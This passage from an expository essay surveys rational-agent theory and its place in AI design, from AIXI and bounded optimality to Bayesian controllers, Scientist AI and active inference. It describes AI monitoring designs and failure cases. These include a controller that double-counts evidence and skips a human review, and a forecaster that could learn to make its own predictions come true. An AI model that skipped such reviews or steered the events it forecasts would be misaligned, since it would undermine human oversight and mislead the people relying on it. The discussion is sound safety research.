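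Engineers can still build approximations of the design. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) presents an agent that predicts with a restricted family of models taken from data compression and samples possible futures instead of adding up all of them. Hutter reports that this one agent learned several modest games (noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a very small version of poker) by trial and error, without being given the rules.

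### A prior that evidence cannot correct

The choice of universal machine U matters little in pure prediction. Switching to another machine changes the total number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, because evidence keeps arriving whatever the predictor does. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this guarantee does not extend to agents whose actions affect what evidence they receive.

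Their main example, the dogmatic prior, assigns high probability to one strange hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but the agent gets no reward ever again once it departs from that policy. Until then, the hypothesis predicts the same observations as ordinary hypotheses, so no observation counts against it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the hypothesis has a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%. The expected reward from departing is then at most about 0.09, even if the agent would earn the full reward when the hypothesis is false. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1.

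AIXI can do worse than random guessing even when it makes no mistake in updating its beliefs or choosing its actions. Suppose a task pays 1 for every correctly predicted bit, and a policy gets one bit in three right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI keeps to that policy and earns a third of the maximum, although guessing at random would earn half.

Leike and Hutter also showed that Pareto optimality, which had seemed to distinguish AIXI, holds for every policy, including doing nothing. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and for every policy there is some computable environment that rewards it and punishes all others. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also gives a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, from taking any action.

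Nobody would choose such priors on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a machine to translate easily into some reference machine only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. The failure also requires an environment in which mistakes may be permanent. In one class of environments, where the agent can always recover and always gives weight to the distant future, the Bayesian agent's results approach the best possible.

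The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it maximised expected utility under its own prior. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions this method as a way to ease AIXI's failure to converge on optimal behaviour. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, which explores in order to guarantee that it does well in the long run, must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

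### Exact answers in smaller worlds

AIXI is an extreme case because it considers every computable world. Exact reasoning can also be infeasible in a small world that the designer has described completely.

A *Bayesian network* is a compact way to write down many related probabilities. It consists of the variables, arrows to each variable from those that directly influence it, and a small table of probabilities for each variable. A full list of joint probabilities for 40 yes-or-no facts about a factory has about a trillion entries. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 320 entries.

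But computing probabilities from a compact description can still be hard. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in an unrestricted network, such as finding the probability of a fault given what the agent has observed, is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. According to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, this means in practice that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network. If every added variable doubles the work, a calculation that takes one second with 40 variables takes 12 days with 60 and about 35,000 years with 80.

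Exact inference is far easier in some classes of Bayesian network, especially those whose arrows form no loops even when their directions are ignored, and designers can aim for these. Designers can also accept approximate answers, as builders of medical systems do when a decision is urgent. Approximation is fast for some networks, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that, like exact inference, it is NP-hard in general.

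Planning also becomes harder when part of the world's state is hidden from the agent. If the agent can always see the full state, known algorithms find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the number of states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that when part of the state is hidden, finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to be harder than NP-complete ones. With hidden state, the agent's best action may depend on everything it has observed so far. With three actions and two possible observations, there are about 600 trillion plans for five steps and about 10³⁰ for six. Some algorithms avoid listing every plan, but no known algorithm is fast on every problem. Leike and Hutter note that the difficulty remains even when actions only gather information and never change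 the hidden state. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm solves every case.

These results all concern worst cases and exact answers, and people face the same obstacles, so the results give no reason to expect people to out-think machines. But any machine must depart from the ideal in some ways, so a builder who wants a "far more rational" machine has to specify which ones.

### The best program for the machine

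In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that a real machine could meet. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, which no machine can achieve in an interesting environment. AI researchers had settled for what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, in which the program eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started computing. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

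Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, ranks programs instead of actions:

best program = argmax V(l, M, E)

Here l is any program that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in the environments E. V reflects the program's computation time because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. For example, a chess program that finds excellent moves but runs out of time has a low V.

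One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a mail-sorting machine that must read each address and route the letter before the next one arrives. In a related calculation, they suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within ten seconds, and that three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The slowest procedure gives the best answer but finishes in time only three times in ten, so its expected value is 0.21. The middle one has an expected value of 0.25. Running all three from fastest to slowest, and using the best answer ready at the deadline, also has an expected value of 0.25.

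Under bounded optimality, the designer uses expected utility to compare programs. The utility function is part of the task definition, and the best program need not contain a utility function, a probability or anything resembling Bayes' rule. A fixed table of responses may be bounded-optimal on a slow enough machine.

A bounded-optimal program always exists for a given finite machine, but knowing this does not help anyone find it. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and they do not claim to know which is best at chess. They prove their results for a simple class of machines that run decision procedures in sequence. They also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine.

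### Deciding what to think about

An agent can also treat its own computations as actions. This is *rational metareasoning*, and its central quantity is the value of information from the factory, with a calculation in place of the test:

value of a computation = expected utility of the choice made after it − expected utility of the choice made now − cost of computing

Suppose an agent estimates that option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 9. Further analysis of B will raise its estimate to 12 with probability 1/4, or lower it to 8 with probability 3/4. The agent will switch to B only in the first case, where it gains 2, so the expected benefit of the analysis is 0.5, before accounting for the computation it uses.

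In 1971, I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". To do this, an agent must work out the value of each possible computation, which itself takes computation and, as Russell and Subramanian observe, is often harder than the original problem. Approximate versions have still been useful. A simple example is a game program that searches one move deeper at a time, so that it always has an answer ready.

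Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. In *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, the researcher specifies a task and a plausible set of mental operations, including the time and effort each takes, derives the best strategy those operations allow, and compares it with what people do. A strategy that makes large errors may still be the best one once time and effort are counted. Edward Vul and colleagues, for example, asked how many possibilities a person should imagine before choosing. When one of two options has a 0.7 probability of being right, someone who imagines a single outcome drawn from the correct probabilities and acts on it is right 58% of the time. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority raises this to 61%, and no number of imagined outcomes can raise it above 70%. If time is short and more decisions are waiting,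 one imagined outcome may be enough.

Some of the ways people depart from *Homo economicus* may save time and computation. A machine with faster hardware could draw more samples in the same time, so this explanation does not make people unbeatable. It also needs independent evidence of how much time and computation decisions require. A researcher who can set these requirements after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look optimal, just as smoking looks optimal if we assume the smoker's utility function favours it.

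### When a different reward works better

If an agent can plan perfectly, its designer can do no better than to give it the designer's own objective, but a limited agent may serve that objective better if it is given a different one. Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis demonstrated this in a simulated foraging task, and Parkes and Wellman used the experiment as an example in their article on *machina economicus*.

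A simulated bird searches a small set of corridors for worms, and the designer scores it by the number it eats. The bird cannot see worms from a distance and plans only a few steps ahead. When the next worm is likely to be further away than that, every plan it considers has an expected reward near zero, so maximising the designer's reward over those few steps gives it no reason to search one place rather than another. The experimenters therefore gave another bird a reward function that also rewarded it for going where it had not been recently. This bird searched fresh places and ate more worms than the bird rewarded only for eating them.

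The second bird pursued something its designer did not want for its own sake, yet it served the designer better than the first bird, which was closer to the rational agent model. This result is evidence against the assumption that a limited agent should contain a faithful copy of its designer's utility function. Designers can still use expected utility to compare candidate rewards by how many worms the bird collects under each.

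### Uncertainty about mathematics

Bayes' rule governs how an agent learns from observation and does not allow for learning by thinking. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must already be certain of all of them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If it is a 7, a perfect Bayesian is as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who has not calculated the digit should assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7, even though doing so is incoherent.

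"Logical Induction" proposes a weaker version of the Dutch book condition. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner revises these prices daily while a slow process of deduction proves theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy, and can lose only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

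Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for distant digits of π. If the digits show no pattern that a fast trader could find, about a tenth of them are 7s, so a trader who bought every share would gain an average of 5 cents per share indefinitely. The price must therefore approach 10 cents. Similarly, if the reasoner can recognise pairs of sentences that cannot both be true, but prices each sentence at 80 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.60 and pay out at most $1. The reasoner must therefore learn to set prices that respect such relationships, often long before a proof settles which sentence is true.

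Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that its beliefs become coherent in the limit. At any finite time its beliefs may be incoherent, and a bookmaker may win a limited amount from it. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computation, does not select which questions to work on, and offers only long-run guarantees. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that a program could use it to assign a probability to another program's cooperation before it can prove whether the other program will cooperate.

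### Trading coherence for accuracy

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that limited agents face a more general conflict between coherence and accuracy. They must choose how to organise their thinking, and the ways that best protect coherence often don't produce the most accurate beliefs.

An agent with limited computation may give inconsistent estimates because more accurate methods are often more complex. If it gives every machine in a factory a 10% chance of a fault, it will never contradict itself. A method that uses sound, heat and age can be much more accurate, but it has many more places where its results may conflict. Estimates may also conflict because the agent uses different methods for different questions. It may judge pumps by their sound, motors by their heat, and the whole production line by how often it stopped last month. Each method may be the best quick one for its question,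 yet the estimates for the parts may imply a different figure for the line than the agent's direct estimate. Using one method for everything would remove the conflict but make some of the answers worse.

Suppose the evidence an agent could gather would support a probability of 0.8 for a fault and 0.2 for no fault, and that faults do occur in 80% of such cases. The agent's quick methods instead give 0.75 and 0.35, which add up to 1.10.

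| What the agent does next | Its two probabilities | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 and 0.35 | 0.345 |
| Makes the two consistent | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.340 |
| Takes another look at the machine | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.330 |

The second look leaves the beliefs just as incoherent as they were, and does three times as much for accuracy as the correction.

Julia Staffel offers a reply in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), where she argues that even thinkers who can never be fully coherent benefit from becoming more coherent, if they do so in the right way. The earlier example of assigning 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite supports her claim. Moving halfway to the nearest coherent forecast, to 0.55 for each, lowers the squared error from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not the event happens.

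Staffel and Thorstad can both be right. Staffel's result compares two sets of beliefs and ignores the computation needed to get from one to the other, whereas Thorstad is concerned with agents that have to do that computation. Correcting two beliefs takes almost no computation, so an agent should do it. For thousands of logically connected beliefs, even checking whether they are coherent is NP-hard. The conflict is therefore mildest when a machine answers a few closely related questions, and most severe when it has beliefs about many subjects and a little more evidence would help.

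### The optimizer's curse

An agent that cannot calculate its options' exact values must estimate them, and choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces another error. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this error the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and an agent estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 1.54. An agent charged 1 for its choice would therefore expect an average profit of 0.54, but would lose 1. With 100 worthless options, the highest estimate averages about 2.5. A machine that searches more options without improving its estimates will therefore overestimate its choice by more, even if nobody is deceiving it.

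Bayes' rule supplies a correction. If the agent's prior for the options' true values is a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and its estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, it should pull each estimate towards the prior mean:

corrected value = prior mean + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − prior mean)

Suppose the true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation τ of 1, the same as the errors. The highest of ten estimates then averages about 2.18. The correction halves this to 1.09, which is the chosen option's average true value, so there is no longer any disappointment on average. When all the options are known to be worth 0, τ is 0 and the correction removes the whole average overestimate of 1.54.

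In these cases the correction shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so it changes the value the agent expects but not the option it picks. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. With the same prior, suppose option A has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, and option B has an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so a Bayesian agent picks B, while a naive maximiser picks A. Estimation errors are also one reason simple rules can beat optimisation on real data.

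The curse is therefore an argument for agents that use Bayesian estimates rather than maximising without them. But the correction depends on the accuracy of the prior. If the ten options are all worthless and the agent believes that their values vary with a standard deviation of 1, it will cut its estimate from 1.54 to 0.77, which is still too high. If the options vary more than it believes, it will shrink its estimates too far and may refuse to pay for something that was worth the price.

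## The engineering record of rational-agent design

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon called the rational agent model "a mature paradigm in current AI design." Engineers had by then spent decades approximating the ideal agent, and some of their approximations were, and still are, routine parts of aircraft, phones and factories. Language models, which now dominate AI, use much less of the rational agent model.

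### The textbook definition

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook since 1995, Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that takes the action it can expect to score highest on a performance measure, given everything it has perceived, its built-in knowledge and the actions open to it. The agent need not know everything or succeed every time, because its rationality depends on the information it had when it chose.

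Many designs fit this definition. Russell and Norvig's simplest agent reacts to its current input by fixed rules, as a thermostat does. More elaborate types keep track of what they cannot see, search for a way to reach a goal, or learn. Only the utility-based type weighs outcomes by probability and utility. If a fixed rule gives the best action in every situation an agent meets, an agent that follows the rule is as rational as any other. AI researchers can therefore accept the definition without building anything Bayesian, so its place in the textbook is only weak evidence of how the systems they build work inside.

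### The turn to probability

In the 1970s most AI researchers avoided probability because a full table of joint probabilities was far too large to fill in. Their expert systems, programs built from specialists' if-then rules, used substitutes. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections, attached a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 to each conclusion and combined these factors rule by rule.

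This method goes wrong when either of two causes could explain the same evidence. Suppose that the factory's false alarms all come from power surges, which occur during one test in five and always set off the alarm. In 1,000 tests, 20 alarms occur with both a fault and a surge, 70 with only a fault, and 180 with only a surge. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 90 in 270, or one third, as before. If the electricity log then shows a surge, the probability drops to 20 in 200, or one in ten, which is what it was before the test. If the log shows no surge, the machine is certainly faulty. A system with the rule "if there is an alarm, suspect a fault" has no natural way to withdraw the suspicion when the log shows a surge.

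Bayesian networks handle such cases without special rules. Judea Pearl, their main developer, set out the method in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Here, the designer draws arrows from "fault" and "surge" to "alarm" and fills in a table of probabilities for each of the three. To find how likely a fault is, the program adds up the probabilities of all the cases that match the evidence, then calculates the share of that total in which the machine is faulty.

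Engineers now use such networks in medical diagnosis and risk assessment. Microsoft's TrueSkill system, which matches players on Xbox, uses a related model to estimate a mean and a spread for each player's skill, and updates both after every match. The decoders that correct transmission errors in 5G phones use a related approximate algorithm. They start with a probability for each received bit and pass probabilities between the bits and the equations that connect them until the decoded bits satisfy the equations.

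### Tracking a moving object

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, came to AI from control engineering. *Agents in the Real World* (Stone, 2003) describes it as an optimal way to combine a noisy prediction based on the past with a noisy current reading.

Suppose that a factory cart is about 10 metres along a track, and that the variance of this estimate (the average squared error) is 1. The cart then drives forward 5 metres, but its wheels may slip, which adds 3 to the variance. The filter predicts a position of 15 metres with a variance of 4. A sensor with a variance of 1 now reads 18 metres. The filter combines the two:

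new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of reading)

K is 0.8, so the new estimate is 17.4 metres, and its variance falls to 0.8. The same formula corrects the optimizer's curse, but here the prediction is the prior mean. If the cart's movement follows a linear equation and all the errors are normally distributed, the result is exactly the one that Bayes' rule gives. The filter needs to store only a mean and a variance, however long the cart has been moving.

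The Apollo spacecraft used a Kalman filter for navigation, and aircraft, drones and phones now use versions of it to combine satellite signals with motion sensor data. The filter provides an agent's beliefs, and control engineers add its preferences as a penalty that grows with the square of the error and of the effort spent correcting it. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, the controller that minimizes the expected penalty treats the filter's estimate as the true state. Together, the filter and controller form a complete Bayesian expected-utility agent, which engineers had in the 1960s and which runs on cheap hardware.

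### Planning with the Bellman equation

The standard model for more general planning is the *Markov decision process*. The agent sees the current state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that the value of a state can be written in terms of the values of the states that may follow it:

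V(s) = max [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

V(s) is the total future reward the agent can expect from state s if it always acts as well as possible. The "max" picks the best action a, R is the immediate reward, s′ stands for each possible next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards.

Suppose that a sound machine earns 10 a day and has a 20% chance of being worn by the next day. A worn machine earns 4 a day. An overhaul costs 10, takes a day, and makes the machine sound again. With γ at 0.9, the agent can set both values to 0 and then repeatedly put its latest values into the right-hand side. Each round extends the plan by one day. For the first four rounds, running the worn machine looks better than overhauling it, but from the fifth round on, overhauling looks better. The values settle at about 69.5 for a sound machine and 52.5 for a worn one. Without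 overhauls, a worn machine is worth only 40.

Firms use this method, or approximations to it, to schedule maintenance, control stock and sell airline seats. They need to know the probabilities and rewards to use it, but reinforcement learning does not require this knowledge. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Suppose it values an action at 50, earns 4 from it, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 60. If it discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9, the experience gives a new estimate of 4 + 0.9 × 60 = 58, so the agent moves its old estimate part of the way from 50 to 58. Q-learning still aims to maximize expected utility, but the agent stores no probabilities and never applies Bayes' rule.

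Agents that learn an explicit model of the world and plan with it are closer to the ideal, but their record is mixed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observe that such agents lead in games and simulations, where designers can supply the rules, but have generally done less well where they must learn the model. One reason they give is that a planner searching for high rewards finds the places where an overconfident model is wrong. They call these places "false treasures", and the problem is a case of the optimizer's curse applied to plans.

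### When part of the state is hidden

If the agent cannot see whether the machine is faulty, it can plan with its probabilities instead. This makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. After each action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief b:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that an alarm has raised the probability of a fault to one third, and that a fault-free machine has a 20% chance of developing a fault each day. If the agent runs the machine for another day, the probability rises to 0.47. If a second test then produces no alarm, the probability falls to 0.10. The Kalman filter performs the same two steps for quantities that vary continuously.

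Exact planning over beliefs is usually too hard to compute, so working systems approximate it. One example is ACAS X, a family of systems designed to replace the collision-avoidance equipment in airliners. During development, engineers assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts, solved a decision process for two approaching aircraft, and stored the results in a large table. In flight, the system estimates probabilities for the positions and speeds of the aircraft, uses them to weight the table entries, and selects the advice with the lowest expected penalty. This method assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it assigns no value to actions whose only benefit is better information.

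Designers do much of the reasoning for such a system before anyone switches it on. Stone describes how a designer looks for a decision that the agent will face often, groups the situations where it arises, and works out what the agent should do in them. His example is a toy robot dog that a child sends from a sunny room into a dark closet, where it can see little until its camera adjusts. He stresses that such a grouping is always an approximation, and that designers must test whether the world fits the model they gave the agent.

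By 2012, "mature" was a fair description of the methods for problems in which someone can list the relevant variables, estimate the probabilities and assign utilities to the outcomes. These methods had standard algorithms and had been used for decades in systems on which lives depend. They did not provide a way to build a machine that could reason about anything, and the field soon turned to a different approach for that.

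### What language models are trained to do

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. In pretraining, the network reads a huge body of text and receives a penalty at each position:

penalty = −log₂ P(actual next token | text so far)

The penalty is 1 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 2 if it gave it 0.25. The training program adjusts the network's billions of weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best on average when the probability it gives each token equals how often that token comes next in similar text. The rule rewards accuracy about what people write, which may differ from what is true.

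A full Bayesian would keep a probability for every possible setting of the weights and average their predictions, whereas ordinary training produces a single setting. Bengio and colleagues warn that when two explanations fit the data equally well, the training penalty does not stop a network from putting all its confidence in one of them.

A network can nevertheless behave like a Bayesian even if nobody designed it to compute a posterior. Suppose its training text consists of records of coin tosses, half from fair coins and half from coins that land heads 90% of the time. After three heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.85 that the coin is biased, so the probability of another head is 0.84. To minimise its training penalty, the network must learn to output 0.84 at that point, by whatever method.

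Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review the evidence on how far this extends. Networks trained on artificial data of this sort can match the correct posterior very closely. Language models trained on ordinary text often break conditions that Bayesian predictions must meet. For instance, shuffling a record of tosses of the same coin should not change the prediction for the next toss, because the order carries no information. Papamarkou and colleagues report that some prompting methods reduce such violations. Bayes' rule therefore describes some of what these models do, but nobody can assume that it will do so on a new task.

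### What reinforcement learning adds

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make the model more useful. For mathematics or programming, the reward may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is the success rate. For open-ended answers, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a separate *reward model* to score each answer. In the usual version, if one answer scores 1 point higher than another, that means a 73% chance that a person prefers it. The reward model is much like a utility function, but developers use it for training, and the finished language model normally runs without it.

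Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The best possible policy under that objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the pretrained model gives a poor answer 80% of the time and a good one 20% of the time, that their rewards are 0 and 1, and that β is 0.5. Training to the optimum raises the good answer to about 65%. A pure maximiser of expected reward would give the good answer every time. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley noted in 2022 that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward in the role of evidence. But the reward is a statement of what the developers want, so this "update"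 does not make the model's beliefs about the world any more accurate.

Calling the reward the model's own utility is also misleading. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a reinforcement learning system uses rewards to train an agent but is separate from that agent. He notes that when DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games, researchers could not add up the scores as if they measured one kind of value, and had to keep rescaling them so that each game gave a useful learning signal. Developers also reward intermediate steps that nobody values for their own sake. A trained model may have learned to pursue reward or something that was only correlated with it in training, and knowing the training objective is not enough to tell which.

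| System | What the designer optimises | Explicit probabilities in use | Explicit utilities in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Fit to data or to expert judgement | For every variable | None, unless added |
| Kalman filter | Squared error of the estimate | Mean and variance of the hidden quantities | None |
| Markov decision process | Expected total reward | For each next state, or none if a finished table replaces them | A value for each state or action |
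| Hidden-state version | Expected total reward | For each hidden state | A value for each belief, often approximate |
| Pretrained language model | Probability given to the actual next token | For the next token only | None |
| Language model after reinforcement learning | Expected reward, often minus a penalty | For the next token only | None |

Much of the rational agent model survives in the training objectives of language models, since pretraining uses a proper scoring rule and reinforcement learning raises an expected value. It describes their behaviour in some settings but not in others. Explicit data structures for beliefs and utilities have almost disappeared, and next-token probabilities are a poor substitute for beliefs about a task. A model that is sure of an answer may divide its probability among several ways of wording it. It may also be nearly certain of its next word when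 the success of the whole answer is uncertain.

### A Bayesian controller around the models

Papamarkou and colleagues are sympathetic to Bayesian methods, and Papamarkou led a 2024 paper arguing that large-scale AI needs Bayesian neural networks. Yet in their 2026 paper they concede that Bayesian methods have produced no major breakthrough in training language models, despite more than thirty years of being applied to neural networks. They write that keeping a full posterior over a language model's weights is still infeasible in realistic systems. Such a posterior may not be useful anyway, because sampling from it has sometimes given worse predictions than a single setting of the weights, though researchers disagree about why.

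Their proposal is to leave the language models as they are and put the Bayesian reasoning in a controller that decides which model or tool to call, when to stop, and when to ask a person. In their main example, the controller oversees several programs that write and check code. It keeps a probability that the current code will pass all its tests. Each message z from program i changes that probability:

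new belief(y) ∝ old belief(y) × P(z | y)^α

Here y is "pass" or "fail", and the controller learns P(z | y) from earlier tasks. The exponent α reduces the effect of unreliable sources. Suppose the controller gives the code a 60% chance of passing, and a safety checker then reports no problems, as it does for 80% of good code and 40% of bad code. The probability of passing rises to 75% if α is 1, but only to 68% if α is 0.5. The controller then compares expected costs. Suppose releasing bad code costs 50, and a human review that always catches bad code costs 10. At 75%, releasing the code without review has an expected cost of 12.5, so the controller requests the review.

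Two further examples use the same method. In one, a controller tracks the probabilities of several possible causes of a computer outage while specialised programs inspect logs and recent changes. In the other, a controller learns over many tasks which program handles each kind of request best, and sometimes tries a program whose performance is uncertain to learn more about it.

Papamarkou and colleagues give four main limits of a Bayesian controller. Its low-dimensional beliefs may look artificial beside the complex internal workings of neural networks. It is hard to estimate how likely a free-form message would be if a piece of code were good or if it were bad. Calculating the exact value of another tool call can use more resources than making the call. Users may also learn less from a few probabilities than from a written explanation. They answer that the controller needs beliefs only about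 what affects its decision, can use past outcomes to learn how to interpret messages, can estimate the value of a call by looking just one step ahead, and can show users the written evidence as well.

They also warn that counting the same evidence twice can easily change a decision. If the controller asks the same checker again and treats an identical report as new evidence, its probability that the code is correct rises from 75% to 86%. The expected loss from releasing the code falls to about 7, so the controller skips the review although it has learned nothing. They propose using smaller exponents and explicitly modeling how sources depend on one another.

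Papamarkou and colleagues describe their examples as sketches of designs, and some details would need work. Their suggested rule for setting α adds up each program's past prediction errors, but only on tasks where the controller consulted it. A good program consulted a hundred times could therefore end up with less weight than a poor one consulted once. A working system would have to average the errors or correct for this in some other way.

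The most important alternative that proponents of the Bayesian controller consider is current practice, in which a language model runs the whole process through prompts and fixed workflows. They accept that this works well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that a lack of explicit probabilities limits it. They expect the controller to help when tasks are long, errors are serious and many tools are available. They also consider robust control, which guards against the worst case, and reinforcement learning, which can learn to choose tools from rewards alone. They reply that explicit beliefs make it easier to weigh the cost of more information and to decide when to hand a problem to a person. These predictions are reasonable, but only a comparison at equal cost could confirm them. The controller also depends on the same conditions as the older methods, which are a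 few well-chosen variables, measurable outcomes and known costs.

### Designs that reject part of the model

Drexler doubts that advanced AI needs to be a single agent. He proposes a collection of AI services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text, designing a part or criticising someone else's design. Each service can satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms trivially. Any system that acts only once or not at all satisfies them, because it cannot reveal inconsistent preferences. A translation program can use any amount of knowledge without having any goal beyond a good translation. A group of rational agents also need not act like one larger rational agent. If one service proposes plans and another looks for flaws in them, the client benefits from their opposition.

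Drexler's argument shows that high ability does not require a broad utility function, but developers may still choose to build agents with broad goals. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading companies are now trying to build general agents that plan and act across almost all human tasks. Drexler also thought it implausible that reinforcement learning on a single system was the best way to develop services as different as witty conversation and skilful driving. A single language model can now handle a very wide range of tasks, though it learned much of this ability by predicting text. Developers still connect such models to specialised tools, much as Drexler described.

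To avoid fixed objectives, Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want, which requires more Bayesian reasoning than the standard model does. Current training with reward models does only part of this. Developers learn the reward from human comparisons but then usually treat it as settled, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. In Russell's design, the objective remains a hidden state, which makes the problem a partially observable decision process and therefore hard to solve. Papamarkou and colleagues include a modest version in their proposal, in which the controller holds priors over costs and utilities and updates them from feedback.

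Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps the Bayesian agent's beliefs but has no utility function. It would answer questions with probabilities and pursue no goals. Its world model generates theories that explain the data and weights each one by its fit with the data times a prior that favours short theories, as AIXI's prior favours short programs. Its inference machine, a neural network, learns to approximate the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

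The Scientist AI is intended mainly to check other AI systems. Suppose that two theories explain the data equally well, and that a proposed action has a 90% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. A network that relied only on the harmless theory would approve the action. The Scientist AI would estimate a 45% chance of harm, and a safety rule with a limit of 1% would block the action. People still have to choose that limit, so they, rather than the machine, decide how to trade harm against benefit.

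Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own, though it can imitate people who do, and that reinforcement learning typically adds goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe two safeguards from LawZero, the non-profit developing the design. The first rewrites the training data so that a statement such as "the Earth is flat" becomes a record of who claimed it and when, and the system must infer whether the claim is true. The second prevents training from rewarding a prediction for its effects on the world.

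Forecasts that influence events complicate this plan. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail may make it fail, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make its own forecasts come true. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking for the probability of an event, assuming the system had given a particular answer, but they admit that ensuring accurate replies to such questions is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues also suggest predicting what would happen in a world the system cannot affect. This removes the incentive, but the prediction may be wrong for the actual world, where people read forecasts and act on them.

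Nobody has shown that the design works at the scale of leading models. Bengio and colleagues say that the methods for sampling theories have so far handled only short theories in narrow fields, using networks much smaller than today's largest. They also leave open which language should define a "short" theory, and a similar choice can ruin AIXI's performance. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio on his podcast, reports critics' concerns that the approach would be less sound in practice and could arrive too late to matter. Bengio now believes that developers can extend the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Such an agent would again combine probabilities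 with a way of choosing actions, but in separate parts that people could inspect.

*Active inference*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain, merges beliefs and preferences instead of separating them. The agent has no utility function. It has a probability distribution over what it will observe, weighted towards what it prefers, and it acts to make those observations happen. An animal, for example, "expects" a body temperature near 37°C and moves into the shade when it is too hot. In a common version, the agent scores each plan as follows:

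score = expected log probability of the outcomes under its preferences + expected information gain

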